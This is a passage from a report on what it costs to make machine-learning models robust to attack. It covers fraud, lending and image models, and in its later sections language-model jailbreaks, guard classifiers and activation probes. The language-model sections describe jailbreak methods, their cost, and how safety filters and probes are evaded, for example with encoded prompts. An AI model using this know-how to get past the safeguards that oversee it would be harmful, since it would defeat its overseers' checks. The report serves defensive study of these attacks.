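Simonetto and colleagues also trained generators on each dataset's own rows and produced a hundred synthetic rows for every real one. Excluding malware, where every model was already robust, some form of extra data improved adversarial training in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and design. The simplest method was best most often, in seven of the 20. It makes a new row by taking half the fields from one real row and half from another of the same class. This needs no generator and so little computing that a small lender could do it on a laptop.

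Making fraud detection robust can take expert knowledge as well as data. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, worked on card payments at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. A fraudster can change the amount, time, location or card, but the model also relies on fields computed from many payments, such as how often a card was used in the past 24 hours. One altered payment therefore changes many fields at once. Recomputing them all during training is slow, so the team built extra models to estimate the changes. They also interviewed fraud experts to judge how hard each change is for a criminal. On their scale, disguising a network address scores 3 points and switching to an entirely different stolen card scores 49. A small firm could not get that knowledge from a downloaded dataset, so it would have to employ people who have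 it or buy from a company that does.

### Accuracy lost on unaltered inputs

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. To make that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard, Bunzel looked for the published clean accuracy of ordinary networks with the same architecture, meaning the same design and size. He found an exact match for 90 models, used a related architecture for another 94, and found no match for the remaining two.

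| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The approximate matches make little difference except on CIFAR-100, where the higher figure is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its match, which implies that the match has an accuracy of 95.3%. That is exactly his figure for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, while his figure for a similar ordinary network on CIFAR-100 is about 81%. The range of 4 to 14 points from exact matches is therefore safer than the headline range of 3.5 to 17.5.

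A few robust models score higher than the models they are matched with, by at most 0.4 points. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 involve the limit on the total change, which is a weaker attack, and their matches are approximate. The one on ImageNet has an exact match. Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published papers and model collections and did not train the networks himself, so differences in training recipes could easily account for gaps that small, but they do not explain average losses of 4 to 14 points.

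An organisation that can choose any model could give up more accuracy. The mean accuracy loss is between 7.7 and 29.5 points compared with the best ordinary model on each benchmark. Part of that gap comes from the ordinary models' newer designs and extra training data, so it overstates the effect of adversarial training.

The loss seems to be smaller on financial data. Melo and colleagues' fraud model performed 4% to 7% worse when nobody attacked, but it avoided a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. On the Lending Club loans, Niewzwaag and colleagues found almost no loss, and the overall accuracy of their simpler neural network rose from 81.5% to 83.4%. But on unaltered applications that network caught only 71.9% of defaulters, down from 77.3%, because it had become more likely to approve loans. A missed defaulter usually costs a lender more than a good customer turned away, so the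 more accurate model could still lose money. The network ranked applicants by risk about as well as before, so the lender could probably catch most of those defaulters again by setting a stricter cut-off.

### Who pays for the lost accuracy

A robustly trained model makes extra mistakes whether or not anyone attacks it. If robust training lowers accuracy by five points, a lender that scores 5,000 applications makes 250 more wrong decisions, and a bank that scores five million makes 250,000 more. The number of extra mistakes grows with use, but the loss per application is the same for both, so lost accuracy doesn't burden small organisations disproportionately, as the fixed cost of a training run does. It may still deter small organisations from robust training, as it does large ones.

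Training the same model faster lowers the cost of computing but does not reduce this loss of accuracy. More data can reduce it, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The large network that Wang and colleagues used has 85.3% clean accuracy when adversarially trained without generated pictures and 93.3% with them. Bunzel's approximate match for it scores 95.3%, so the generated pictures reduce the loss from ten points to two.

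Anyone can get most of that improvement on everyday photographs by using public generators. For specialised data, an organisation with many examples of its own can probably train a better generator than one with few, and would then gain more robustness and lose less accuracy. An organisation's size may therefore matter more for the data it provides than for the computing power, at least for images. The advantage looks smaller for tables, where mixing existing rows often works as well as using a generator.

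## Cheaper ways to train a robust model

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into generating the attacks, so researchers have looked for attacks that need fewer steps or reuse computation that training already does.

### Free and fast training

Shafahi and colleagues made the attack "free" by extending the backward pass used to update the weights as far as the input, so that it also gives the change to each pixel that would raise the loss. Their method updates the weights and the attack together, and repeats this *m* times on the same batch of pictures so that each picture goes through several attack steps. It divides the number of passes through the training pictures by *m* to keep the total work constant. The attack on each new batch starts from the final pixel changes for the previous batch.

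With eight repeats on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for an ordinary model and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Accuracy against 20-step PGD attacks was 46.8%, a percentage point higher than with PGD training. Training on ImageNet took two days on four P100 processors, which would cost about $300 at the P100 price given earlier. Two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors.

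Increasing the number of repeats from two to ten raised robust accuracy from 33.9% to 46.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9%. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, point out that finding a good number may take several runs, which reduces the saving.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to an older attack that takes a single large step, the fast gradient sign method. Researchers had given up on it for training because PGD easily fooled the resulting models. Wong and colleagues changed the starting point. Their attack first moves every pixel by a random amount within the limit, then takes one step:

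$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big[\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x+\delta_0),y)\big]$$

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was measured against 50-step PGD, except in the last row, which comes from the original 2017 work and used a weaker attack.

| Training method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
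|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no random start | 12.4 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 12.2 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 12.1 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Free training, eight repeats | 20.9 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| Seven-step PGD | 68.8 | 82.5% | 50.7% |
| Seven-step PGD, as first published | 4,966 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

All the rows except the last use tricks from DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly. One trick varies the learning rate so that training needs fewer passes through the data, and another does the arithmetic at lower precision. These tricks cut PGD training from 83 hours to 69 minutes, although the original work also used a different network. Switching to a single step saves another 57 minutes but lowers robust accuracy by 4.6 points. Much of the speed of "fast" adversarial training therefore comes from tricks for training ordinary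 networks, which also speed up PGD.

Later single-step methods lose less accuracy. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same small network with more than twenty methods, three times each. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 117 minutes and reached 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, a single-step method, took 43 minutes and reached 50.0%. Wong and colleagues' method reached 43.1% on average, but results varied widely between runs. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD. In their results, single-step methods surpass PGD only when PGD is used without weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights. Adding weight averaging to PGD took 1% more time and raised robust accuracy by six points.

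LIET saves 74 minutes on this small network, worth about $4 at the median H100 price. The saving is much larger for the billion-parameter transformer in the earlier estimate, where ten-step PGD adds about $57,000 to an $8,600 training run. By the same formula, a single-step attack would add about $5,700 and a two-step attack about $11,500. If single-step training works at that scale, it removes most of the extra cost in the one case where computing is a serious barrier.

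### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in Wong and colleagues' results come from catastrophic overfitting. At some point in single-step training, often within one pass through the data, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost nothing, while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or rises. Teymourian and colleagues, who developed the single-step method SORA, trained a network that failed in this way. It correctly classified 85.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 86.0% under the single-step attack and 0.06% under ten-step PGD. A team that tested it only with the attack used in training would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

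Such a network has learned to resist changes of one particular size. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network against steps of 8/255 and then tested it with single steps of other sizes. It classified 91% of pictures correctly at 5/255 but only 38% at 3/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist. Training attacks of a fixed size always land at about the same distance from the original picture. The network can lower its loss by bending its decision boundary around that spot, which leaves a pocket of wrong answers closer to the original. PGD takes smaller steps, so it finds the pocket that a single large step jumps over.

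A random start varies where the attack lands, but not always enough to protect the model. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' method gave a small network 42.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but a wider network got 0%. A team that copies a working method and changes only the network can therefore end up with no protection.

Researchers have not agreed on a cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a gradual drift in the weights.

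A team can detect the collapse by running PGD on a few hundred held-out images after each pass through the data, and go back to an earlier copy of the model if robust accuracy plunges. But the earlier copy may not be very good. When Wong and colleagues trained without a random start and stopped early, their model had 38.9% robust accuracy and only 71.1% clean accuracy.

### How SORA adapts the step

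SORA tries to prevent the collapse by shortening the step when the loss starts to curve. Let *g* be the gradient at the start of the step, *p* the signs of its entries, and *g*′ the gradient at the end of the step. If the loss follows a quadratic curve along the step, the size that raises it most depends on how much the gradient has changed along the way. In practice SORA uses

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

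The denominator of *v* is the sum of the absolute values in *g*. If the loss rises in a straight line, *g*′ equals *g*, *v* is 1, and SORA uses the maximum step. If the slope flattens or reverses, *v* falls. With Teymourian and colleagues' settings, the maximum step is 16/255, and the step starts to shrink once *v* drops below about 0.68, reaching about 6/255 at *v* = 0.2. SORA then picks a random step between zero and α\* for each colour value of each pixel, so the attacks vary in size.

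The adjustment adds almost no computation, because the attack already uses *g* and the backward pass that updates the weights produces *g*′. That pass happens too late to change the current attack, so SORA keeps a running average of *v* and applies it to the next batch.

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA on CIFAR-10 and on harder data, including PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for one small network. N-FGSM is a single-step method with a wider random start.

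| Training method | Forward + backward passes | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2 + 2 | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 + 2 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 2 + 2 | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 + 3 | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 + 11 | 46.2% | 50.7% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA rarely shortened its step and did no better than N-FGSM. On the tissue images, it avoided a collapse that affected most other single-step methods. ELLE, a single-step method that reached 34.6% there, took twice as long to train and used three times the memory.

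For the tissue pictures, however, two-step PGD looks like the better choice. It takes 50% more computation than SORA but scores five points higher, and it beat SORA on all four network designs tested. Ten-step PGD scores another ten points higher. A laboratory that can afford to train such a small network can probably afford the extra steps.

### The cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods "hide large tuning costs". A method may need a different step size or amount of noise for each dataset, and published training times leave out the runs that found the right values. They tried seven settings of N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, and robust accuracy against ten-step PGD ranged from 0.8% to 37.1%. The best setting for PathMNIST lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. They also tried five settings of GradAlign, another single-step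 method, on PathMNIST, and robust accuracy stayed below 9% in all of them.

SORA has the same problem to some extent. Its developers chose two of its three settings on PathMNIST, which gives it an advantage in the comparison on that dataset. Across the 27 combinations they tried there, its robust accuracy against ten-step PGD ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. Changing one setting from its recommended value cut it from 45.6% to 19.9%. The recommended values prevented a collapse on every other dataset, but a team with unusual images cannot be sure they will work.

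A few trial runs can use up the saving from a single-step method. Six such runs need more passes than one run of ten-step PGD, and four runs of N-FGSM take longer than one run of PGD by Pan and Yao's measured times. A team with no specialist would do better to start with PGD, weight averaging and the DAWNBench tricks, and to reduce the number of attack steps only if training is too expensive. It should still check the result, because TRADES, a popular multi-step variant, failed on PathMNIST with two of the four network designs, giving the same answer for every picture.

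Delaying the attacks is a safer way to save money. Gupta and colleagues, then at IBM and the University of Illinois, trained on ordinary pictures until the loss levelled off, then switched to PGD. They had noticed that a finished robust model treats attacks from early in its training almost like unaltered pictures. Those attacks target a network that is still changing quickly, so most of the work of generating them is wasted. Delaying them made training up to 2.5 times faster with similar or better accuracy, as long as the switch came before the planned drop in the learning rate. Ordinary training of their larger network took 2.2 hours on two V100s, and full adversarial training took 14.7 hours. At the V100 price used earlier, the full run costs $75, and a run 2.5 times faster costs $30.

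### Reusing a robust model

IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses* describes how a firm that regularly retrains its model can do robust training once and transfer the protection to later models. The method applies to certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, one way to get such a guarantee, makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. Adding adversarial training strengthens the guarantee but multiplies the training overhead by at least five.

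With IBM's method, an organisation puts one model, the teacher, through full robust training. It then trains each new model, the student, to match the teacher's outputs on noisy pictures, which adds only one forward pass through the teacher. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, report that this made certified training on CIFAR-10 eight times faster on average across three generations of network designs, with comparable robustness. If robust training costs five times as much as ordinary training and a firm trains a new model every quarter, the method would cut the year's cost from 20 ordinary runs to about eight, five for the teacher and one for each of the three students.

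The teacher must recognise the same classes as the student, so a firm with its own categories cannot download a ready-made one. However, IBM found that a small, quick-to-train teacher also works. Transfer does not remove the extra computation needed for the majority vote, which classifies many copies of the picture for every prediction. This computation grows with use, so it does not burden small organisations more.

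Training even one robust teacher may cost too much when the model is very large. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to text. An attack on one version of CLIP often fails on a version with a different design, so they used an ordinary version as the teacher for another. The simplest form of this method made the student less accurate on unaltered pictures, with accuracy on one set of food photographs falling from 75% to 61%. A slower first stage of training largely prevented this drop. The team showed that the teachers resist attacks made on other versions when the changes are at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit, which is only weak evidence that they resist larger changes.

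An organisation can also take an ordinary model that someone else has trained and make it robust by further training, known as fine-tuning. Parameter-efficient methods update only a small share of the weights. LoRA, the best-known of these methods, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared LoRA with a method that updates only the 5% or so of the original weights with the largest gradients under attack. They fine-tuned a vision transformer with 85 million parameters on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

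| Weights updated | Peak memory | Hours | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.6 GiB | 4.9 | 85.0% | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| LoRA | 6.1 GiB | 7.1 | 79.5% | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Selected 5% | 5.6 GiB | 4.8 | 82.6% | 41.6% | 14.3% |

Updating fewer weights saves little because every attack step still runs through the whole network. The sparse method uses 15% less memory but takes the same time as updating all the weights. LoRA takes 46% longer and loses most of its robustness on Tiny-ImageNet. The memory saving grows with the size of the model. Wang, Ding and Wang calculate that it would reach 4.5 GiB for a much larger transformer, which could determine whether a job fits on a graphics card that a small firm already owns. A small firm can fine-tune all the weights of an ordinary-sized model in an afternoon.

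### Cleaning the picture first

Some defences alter the picture before the model classifies it. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to every pixel and then apply a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to smooth away small changes while keeping edges sharp. They do this in training and in use, with negligible extra computing. On a CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training, the combination raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0.2% to 36.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 67.9%.

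When the team used an attack that takes the noise into account, the 36.5% fell to 18.9%. PGD uses the gradient to find a harmful change, and random noise or a filter can make the gradient misleading. PGD then fails even though harmful changes still exist, which researchers call gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the defence can average the gradient over many random draws of the noise, or replace the filter with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

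Many earlier defences looked strong because their designers had tested them only with standard attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing every proposed defence with an adaptive attack. The tester designs this attack after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how the defence works and staying within the agreed limit on changes. Designers followed this advice, but often badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

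Stalder and colleagues tested their defence this way and found it less impressive but still useful. Combined with adversarial training, their best model reached 74.3% robust accuracy under standard AutoAttack, just above the 73.7% of Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, with only about 35% of the training computation. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, it scored 73.0%, slightly below the record. Its clean accuracy was 90.1%, compared with the record model's 93.7%. The team also designed an attack aimed at the filter. The defence still helped, but its unusually large advantage against bigger changes disappeared, and the team attributes that advantage to gradient masking. Nearly matching the record with about a third of the computation is a good result, but outsiders have more reason than the designers to look for an attack that breaks the defence.

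### What a proper test takes

The computing for a good test is usually affordable. Wong and colleagues attacked each picture with 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, 500 in all. For 10,000 test pictures, that takes as much computing as 67 ordinary passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. On the smaller network that Gupta and colleagues timed, the test takes about one GPU-hour. If the defence uses random noise and the attack averages over 20 draws at every step, it takes about 19 GPU-hours, or $50 at the V100 price.

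The skill needed to test a defence is harder to buy. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy broke all thirteen defences, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. The tester has to understand why a defence seems to work and then find a way around it. A failed attack may mean the defence is good or the tester missed something.

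A tester who runs several attacks should count a picture as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40% of the pictures, with no overlap. Tested against either attack alone, the model has a robust accuracy of 60%. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the pictures, so the true figure is at most 20%.

Adversarial training with PGD is easier to test than a preprocessing defence because it adds no noise or filter that could interfere with the attack. It has also held up against years of attempts to break it. A small organisation can run AutoAttack on a model trained this way and get a fairly reliable score. If it uses a preprocessing defence instead, it may have to use the money saved on training to pay someone who can attack the defence properly.

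The table compares each method with a more expensive alternative from the same study. The rows use different networks and attacks, so their accuracies can't be used to rank the methods. The last column is a judgement based on the failures described above.

| Method | Training cost | Robust accuracy | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step PGD | 3 + 3 passes, against 11 + 11 for ten-step PGD | CIFAR-10: 42.3% against 46.2%; PathMNIST: 40.8% against 50.7% | Low |
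| Delayed PGD | Up to 2.5 times faster than full PGD | Similar or better | Low |
| Free training | 785 minutes, against 5,418 for seven-step PGD | 46.8% against 45.8% | Moderate, to choose the number of repeats |
| Fast training | 12 minutes, against 69 for seven-step PGD | 46.1% against 50.7% | High on new data, because of collapse |
| SORA | 2 + 2 passes, against 11 + 11 for ten-step PGD | CIFAR-10: 43.8% against 46.2%; PathMNIST: 35.5% against 50.7% | Moderate, to check its settings |
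| Robust transfer | 8 times faster than certified training | Comparable certified robustness | Moderate, to train a suitable teacher |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46% more time and 6% less memory than updating all weights | 38.6% against 41.2% | Moderate |
| Sparse fine-tuning | Same time and 15% less memory than updating all weights | 41.6% against 41.2% | Moderate |
| Noise and filter with adversarial training | About 35% of the record model's computing | 73.0% against 73.7% | High, to design an adaptive attack |

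## Language models and defences supplied by others

Whoever trains a model bears the costs described so far, and small organisations almost never train language models, the networks that predict text and run chatbots. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, ordinary training of the 7-billion-parameter version would take about 1.25 million GPU-hours and cost $4.2 million at the median H100 price. A small firm rents or downloads such a model instead, so someone else may already have paid to make it robust.

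### Renting, downloading or training

A hosted model runs on the supplier's machines, and the customer pays by the token. *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's page for its cheapest model, lists prices starting at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same for requests of up to 100,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). At these prices, a lender whose assistant answers 5,000 enquiries a year, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 for each, would pay about $2.25 a year. That price includes whatever robust training the supplier has done, so the lender pays for robustness in proportion to use and the supplier bears the fixed cost.

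The supplier of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model. The user gets the supplier's robust training for free but has to pay to run the model. One H100 GPU rented around the clock costs about $29,700 a year at the median price, whether it handles ten enquiries a day or ten thousand. The user also pays for any further robust training.

An organisation that trains its own language model pays the full cost of making it robust. But ordinary training already costs millions, and it is this expense, rather than the added cost of robustness, that stops small organisations from training their own models.

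### Adversarial training for language models

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, but a token in a text either stays the same or becomes a different token. Attackers therefore search for tokens to add or swap, and each step of the search may run the model more than a hundred times. Repeating that search throughout training takes a lot of computing.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search by attacking the numbers inside the network. Each layer turns the tokens into lists of numbers, called hidden states, which can change by any small amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, give the goal in a form close to this:

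$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x;\,h+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *h* for the hidden states at a chosen layer and δ for the attacker's change to *h*. The first term keeps the model accurate on unaltered text, the second trains it against the worst permitted change, and λ sets the balance between the two.

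Even latent training uses about two thirds of its computing for the attack. He and colleagues reduce the computing needed in two ways. First, they freeze the model and train only a correction to its hidden states. The correction is low-rank, meaning it can move the hidden states in only a few directions, and it adds at most 0.02% to the number of parameters. Second, they compute the attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights.

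The team fine-tuned three language models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. A gradient-guided attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against the undefended models. Each table cell gives the number of operations per training step, in trillions, followed by the attack's success rate after training.

| Model | Token-level training | Latent training | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|
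| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3,750; 58% | 167; 2% | 140; 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 331; 35% | 66; 10% | 39; 26% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 162; 19% | 29; 14% | 20; 33% |

The low-rank method uses 29.6% fewer operations per step than latent training on average, but only 16% fewer on the largest model. It also gives weaker protection on all three models. Attacks that added random tokens succeeded 38% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 6% after full latent training. Protection is also sensitive to the amount of thinning. Removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised the attack's success rate on Pythia from 33% to 89%.

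The low-rank method saves too little money to matter much. A thousand steps of latent training on the 8-billion-parameter model take about 17 minutes on an H100 and cost about a dollar, and the low-rank method saves 15 cents of that. Its lower memory use is more useful. In measurements by He and colleagues, its peak memory use was 57% to 74% lower than that of latent training. By a common rule of thumb, updating every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100. The low-rank method might need 33 to 55, so a firm could run it on a single processor. A firm that can rent two processors for an hour should probably use latent training, because it gives better protection.

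In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used token-level attacks on classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, usually with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. In one spam-filter test, adversarial training cut the success rate from 50% to below 10% using only 0.001% of the computing used to train the original model. For the largest model, that much training would cost a dollar or two.

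All these results are for classifiers, which choose between two answers. A chatbot can go wrong in many more ways, so its developer needs a much wider range of attacks to train on, and it is harder to judge whether an attack has worked.

### Whether small models are easier targets

Small organisations often choose small models because they run on cheap hardware. Howe and colleagues found that making a model larger does not reliably protect it. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

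With adversarial training, larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation in total. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker put the added text in a slightly different place than in training. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the text at the start.

Howe and colleagues then compared what attackers and defenders gain from extra computing. At every model size they tested, when a defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computing to keep the same 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, very large models could take more computing to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates well beyond the models in the study.

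*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The table compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. It gives the computing used per request, in trillions of operations, up to the point where half the requests have succeeded.

| Type of attack | Computing, 0.5B → 7B | Increase | Success within ten steps |
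|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 → 399.7 | 20 times | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 → 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% → 97% |
| Stock templates | 8.2 → 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% → 94% |

The 20-fold increase applies only to the gradient-guided search, and most of it arises because the larger model takes more compute to run. Each step of the search runs the target model about 130 times, and the larger model is about 15 times the size. Any greater resistance therefore accounts for an increase of only about a third (20 divided by 15).

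Neither figure would deter an attacker. The gradient-guided runs took at most ten GPU-hours for 200 requests, so each request took at most three minutes and cost at most 17 cents, even at the H100 price. The other attacks are cheaper and work almost as well on the larger model. An attacker can also prepare an attack on a small open model and try it on another model. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked 15% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter one.

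Training can affect a model's resistance to attack more than size does. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Template attacks succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of instruction training and 90% after the last, so a user who downloads the finished version is less protected than with the earlier one. Users of small models are somewhat easier targets, but moving from half a billion to seven billion parameters would help them little.

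### What guard models cost

A supplier can also protect a model with a separate filter that screens requests and replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut this cost with a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's own hidden states:

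$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}h_t + b)$$

For each token *t*, the probe multiplies the hidden states *h* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe takes only roughly 377,000 operations per token in Cunningham and colleagues' example. Even a small separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token. In Anthropic's new system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a full guard model.

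| Guard system | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per million attacks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds less than 1% to running costs if the older one still adds about 24%. The weakness rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the evidence that the newest system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer than the two before it.

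Other suppliers report similar savings. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind warn that screening everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model guard. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attacks designed to get past them.

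In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate probe on a large model from their company, Reflection AI. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a guard that read only the text caught 72.7%. The probe slowed output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but it used an extra processor and more than a million labelled training passages. Those costs are negligible when divided among thousands of customers. A firm that runs its model on one processor would double its hardware bill by copying this arrangement, and would also have to find the labelled data.

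Customers of a hosted model normally cannot see its hidden states, so they cannot add a probe. They can add a separate guard, and many are free to download. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 of them, including their own, in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. On a public set of English requests, the guards' F1 scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms, ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Small guards did nearly as well as large ones on this set. The version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.85 and took 37 milliseconds per check, while the 8-billion version scored 0.86 and took 153. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with 0.3 billion parameters came within 1.7 points of the best average score on harmful prompts.

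Scores on public tests can mislead, because a guard may have seen similar prompts in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 new ones. The accuracy of another guard, Granite Guardian 3.2, fell by only 6.3 points, so a small firm would benefit from testing several guards on its own prompts.

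False alarms also take up staff time. In *TRACE* (2026), one of the better-balanced guards, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. At those rates, a firm that receives 1,000 messages a day, ten of them harmful, would catch nine harmful messages and wrongly flag 90 harmless ones. Ordinary customer messages are probably easier to judge than the test prompts, so the firm may see fewer false alarms. When attackers encoded their prompts, even leading guards scored below 40% in judging the main model's reasoning and replies.

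A free guard model can be expensive per check when traffic is light. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a guard with 8 billion parameters, takes an average of 0.111 seconds per check on one A100 processor. A thousand checks a day would keep the processor busy for under two minutes, but renting it all day would cost about $81 at the H100 price, or 8 cents per check. A hosted model like Haiku 5.5 costs about 0.02 cents for a check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200.

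But the hosted check may be too slow. The company behind *Persona Guardrail* (2026) wanted its guard to answer within 100 milliseconds. Hosted models could not do so consistently because of network and supplier delays, so the company ran open-weight guards itself. For a small firm, a guard with 0.3 or 0.6 billion parameters on an ordinary graphics card may be the best compromise.

### Protection after fine-tuning

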